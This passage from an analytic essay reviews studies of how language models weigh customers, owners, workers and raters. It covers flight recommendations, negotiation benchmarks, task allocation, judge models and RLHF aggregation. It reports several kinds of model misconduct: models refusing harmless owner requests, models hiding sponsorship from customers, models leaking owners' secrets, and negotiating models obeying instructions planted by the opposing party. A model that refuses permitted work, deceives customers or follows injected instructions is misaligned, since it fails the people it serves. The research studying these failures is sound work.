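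To get numbers, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000, and fitted the formula

log-odds of the sponsored flight = a + b·(p0 − p1)/m + g·r·p1.

Here p1 is the price of the sponsored flight, p0 is the price of the other flight, m is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The weight on the customer is b, the weight on the company is g, and a is a baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight whatever the stakes. Under this formula, paying an extra $300 counts as a loss of 0.3 for a customer with $1,000 and 0.003 for one with $100,000. By choosing it, the researchers decided in advance how to compare rich and poor customers.

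Most models responded more to the customer's stakes than to the commission. For Qwen-3 235B with reasoning switched on, the customer's weight, b, was 0.80 and the company's weight, g, was 0.23, a ratio of about 3.5. If we double the company's utility and halve g, the formula's predictions stay the same, but the ratio becomes about 7.

Some of the estimates make no sense as weights. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning had estimated weights of −0.12 for the customer and −0.35 for the company, which would mean it was working against both. Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning had zero for both. A more likely explanation is that these models nearly always made the same recommendation, which shows only that their weights lie on one side of a break-even point.

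Wu and colleagues also told the models whose interests to serve. Most adjusted their recommendations, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. These two models may have misread the instruction, so the result doesn't establish that they give customers almost no weight. Another instruction was to weigh the customer and the company equally, which has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for their utilities.

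In a second experiment, the customer asked for a particular flight that was not sponsored. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

### Owners and the people they bargain with

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, use a 75-item test called PrincipalBench, in which an assistant acts for its owner in dealings with another party. (Li works for Pine AI, a company whose assistants negotiate bills by phone.) In one example, a woman asks $15,000 for her car but would accept $12,000, and tells the assistant to keep the lower figure secret. The assistant fails if it reveals her minimum, gives in to pressure from the buyer or hints that she is eager to sell. It also fails if it refuses a harmless request from her, such as to summarise her own notes.

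Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of the items, with three versions of the instructions for each. Nine models failed less than 20% of the time, three failed between 54% and 75% of the time, and one was in between. The three worst models refused legitimate requests in 67% of conversations and leaked secrets in 3%. The nine best refused legitimate requests in 14% and leaked secrets in 12%.

No weight on the owner's interests explains the refusals, because when an assistant won't summarise Ana's notes, she loses and nobody gains. A high failure rate therefore doesn't imply that the owner has a low weight. Leaks look more like the result of a low weight, because the buyer gains from them, but Li and Shi attribute them to a tendency, learned in training, to agree with whoever is speaking.

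Li and Shi tried to improve loyalty by giving models seven rules to follow, and by training smaller models to imitate a larger one that had the rules. With both methods, models leaked less only by refusing more. They consider this tradeoff a structural limit, though experiments with a few methods can't show that no better one exists.

The test mostly can't detect too much loyalty, because an assistant that gave the buyer no weight could get full marks on everything except some items about other people's secrets.

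Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measures how much an owner loses when the assistant negotiating for them reveals the worst terms they would accept. The other side follows a script and responds by offering exactly those terms. A simple rule-based negotiator obtained 70% of the available gain for its owner, but none when Liu added one sentence revealing the owner's limit.

Liu tested 17 models that anyone can download and run. The models revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, and 48% of all their agreements broke at least one duty to the owner. If a euro matters equally to both sides, revealing the limit just transfers money from the owner to the other side, so an assistant would do it deliberately only if its owner weight were 1 or less. Gullibility seems a better explanation than a low owner weight, because the models ran with little or no reasoning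 and, when the other side's message contained a planted instruction, obeyed it in 5% to 57% of cases.

### Handing out work

An assistant may also have to divide something among many people, none of whom is its owner. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 models handed out maths problems and factual questions to 12 workers, which were smaller language models of varying ability. Each task counted as a benefit to the worker who received it, like a paid job. There were 63 runs of 50 tasks each.

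The researchers measured efficiency as the number of correct answers relative to their cost. They measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means all workers got the same number of tasks and 0 means one worker got them all. A model's overall score is the product of the two, averaged over the runs.

| Who hands out the tasks | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest score of the models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
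| Kimi-K2 (most equal of the models) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient of the models) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest score of the models) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the workers with the best records | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

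Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference, putting total output ahead of equality. All 20 models distributed tasks less equally than random choice did. But the last rule in the table is far more efficient than any of the models, and a manager who cared only about output could have followed it. The models may have been selecting workers to maximise output but choosing the wrong ones, since they had data from only the three most recent rounds.

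"Utilitarian" also means something different here than it does for Harsanyi. If a task is worth the same to every worker, the equally weighted sum of their utilities depends only on how many tasks the manager hands out, not on who gets them. The output goes to the community as a whole. So the benchmark measures how models trade output against equality and doesn't yield a weight for each worker. That trade-off is also unstable, since threats or temptations in the instructions made the models distribute tasks more equally.

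### Judges whose weights drift

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers during training. If an answer affects several people, the judge has to estimate how well it serves each of them and decide how much each person counts. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a Harsanyi-style weighted sum as the ideal score and ask whether judges apply the same weights each time.

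In one study, researchers wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each. The versions differed in wording, layout or the order in which they discussed the travellers, but the plan stayed the same. Three models scored every version. In one case, discussing three travellers in a different order raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5. For good and middling plans, the variance in scores between versions was almost twice as large with eight travellers as with two.

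A single score doesn't show whether the judge has changed its weights or its estimates of how satisfied people are. Zheng and colleagues therefore asked Gemini-3-Flash to state both for each traveller. They kept its satisfaction estimates and replaced each weight with its average across versions, so that any resulting change in the score came from the weights.

Drifting weights matter most when a plan suits some people much better than others. Suppose a judge moves from weights of 0.5 each for Ana and Ben to 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. The score for giving Ana the early slot rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the score for two middling slots falls only from 0.65 to 0.64. With eight travellers, drifting weights moved a plan's score by an average of 14% of the typical spread between versions, and by about 38% or more in the most affected 5% of cases.

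Drifting weights accounted for only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores, so most of the instability had other causes. It is also uncertain whether the weights a judge states when asked are the ones it applies when it gives a single overall score.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues have the judge estimate each person's satisfaction separately, and fix the weights before the judge is given any plan. People whose requirements are harder to meet get more weight. In their example, a traveller with four strict requirements and two mild ones gets a weight of 0.67, and one with only two mild requirements gets 0.09. A travel planner trained with this method averaged 7.07 for group satisfaction on 650 new tasks, compared with 6.50 for a planner whose judge gave a single overall score.

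But fixed equal weights made the scores about as stable, so stability is no reason to prefer these particular weights. Giving one traveller seven times another's weight is a moral choice, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their weights may not be the only correct ones. Travellers who know the rule could also gain influence by listing more strict requirements.

### Weights from pooled ratings

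Developers train many language models partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that differences in score predict the raters' choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model learns from all the raters' comparisons, so it has to combine conflicting preferences.

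Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard training combines raters' preferences by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each answer independently.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the scores of a best-fitting reward model rank answers by their actual win rates. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same alternatives. If the model predicts that an answer will win less often than it actually does, raising that answer's score improves the fit, so at the best fit every answer's predicted and actual win rates match.

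Suppose half the raters share Ana's preferences and half share Ben's, and the options are to give Ana the early slot (x), give Ben the early slot (y), or give each of them a middling slot (z). To compute the Borda ranking, we give an option one point each time a rater prefers it to another option.

| Option | Points from Ana | Points from Ben | Total | Total if we add a near-copy of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
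| x | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| y | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Near-copy of x | – | – | – | 2 |

The three options tie, and they would still tie if z were almost as good as the early slot for both patients. The last column adds another version of x that both patients find very slightly worse, and x then wins. Without this extra option, Ana's gain of 0.4 from moving from z to x and Ben's loss of 0.7 count equally, at one point each, as they would if Ana's weight were 1.75 times Ben's. With it, her gain counts as two points and his loss still counts as one, as if her weight were 3.5 times his. Nobody chose either ratio, and both depend on which answers the developer happened to collect.

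Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this problem is likely in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

Borda count can also neglect people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose seeing the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. Showing it raises average utility by 3.2, but most raters vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Borda count ranks answers by average utility if raters' disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. In the grant example they don't, because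 income affects how people feel about this particular answer.

The same thing happens when developers combine ratings for different purposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on the helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25% for the model trained on both. The balance between helping the user and protecting others thus depended on which ratings were used in training.

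Later work shows that the problem isn't limited to Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons generally can't identify the answer with the highest total utility, even when there are only two answers, because they don't measure how strongly people care. They also report a proof by Ge and colleagues that when a reward model must calculate its scores from a fixed set of features, it can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers to it. No set of positive weights on the raters could produce that ranking, so a model that produces it has no Harsanyi weights.

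The standard account doesn't fit every developer either. Many take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win. Another popular method, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it has the same aggregation problem, because it contains no theory of whose preferences count.

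All these results concern the weights given to raters, who usually aren't the people an assistant's actions affect. If raters judge only how well an answer serves the person asking, Ben gets no weight, however fairly the developer pools the raters' votes.

### What OpenAI's rules specify

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists three goals: to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm to users or others, and protect the company from legal and reputational harm. These goals can conflict, and OpenAI instructs the model to follow a chain of command. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, an earlier version put OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's.

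A chain of command ranks instructions, whereas Harsanyi's weights apply to people's utilities. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, calls the structure "deontological", meaning it works through rules instead of adding up good and bad effects. Ben gives the assistant no instructions, so he has no place in the chain. Rules against serious harm can protect him, but missing an early appointment is hardly that serious. If Ana tells the assistant to take the slot, then under the chain of command it should take it for her, however much more Ben would gain from it.

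OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. This rules out an assistant that gives the slot to Ben on its own initiative because he needs it more. OpenAI could still have impartial reasons for wanting its models to follow instructions, like those for loyalty in the previous section.

The chain of command also makes the flight experiment harder to interpret. The travel company writes the assistant's instructions, so it has the developer's role and outranks the customer. A model that recommends the sponsored flight may therefore be obeying the chain of command, unless one of OpenAI's rules forbids it. But OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so GPT-5.1's recommendations may not be what OpenAI intended.
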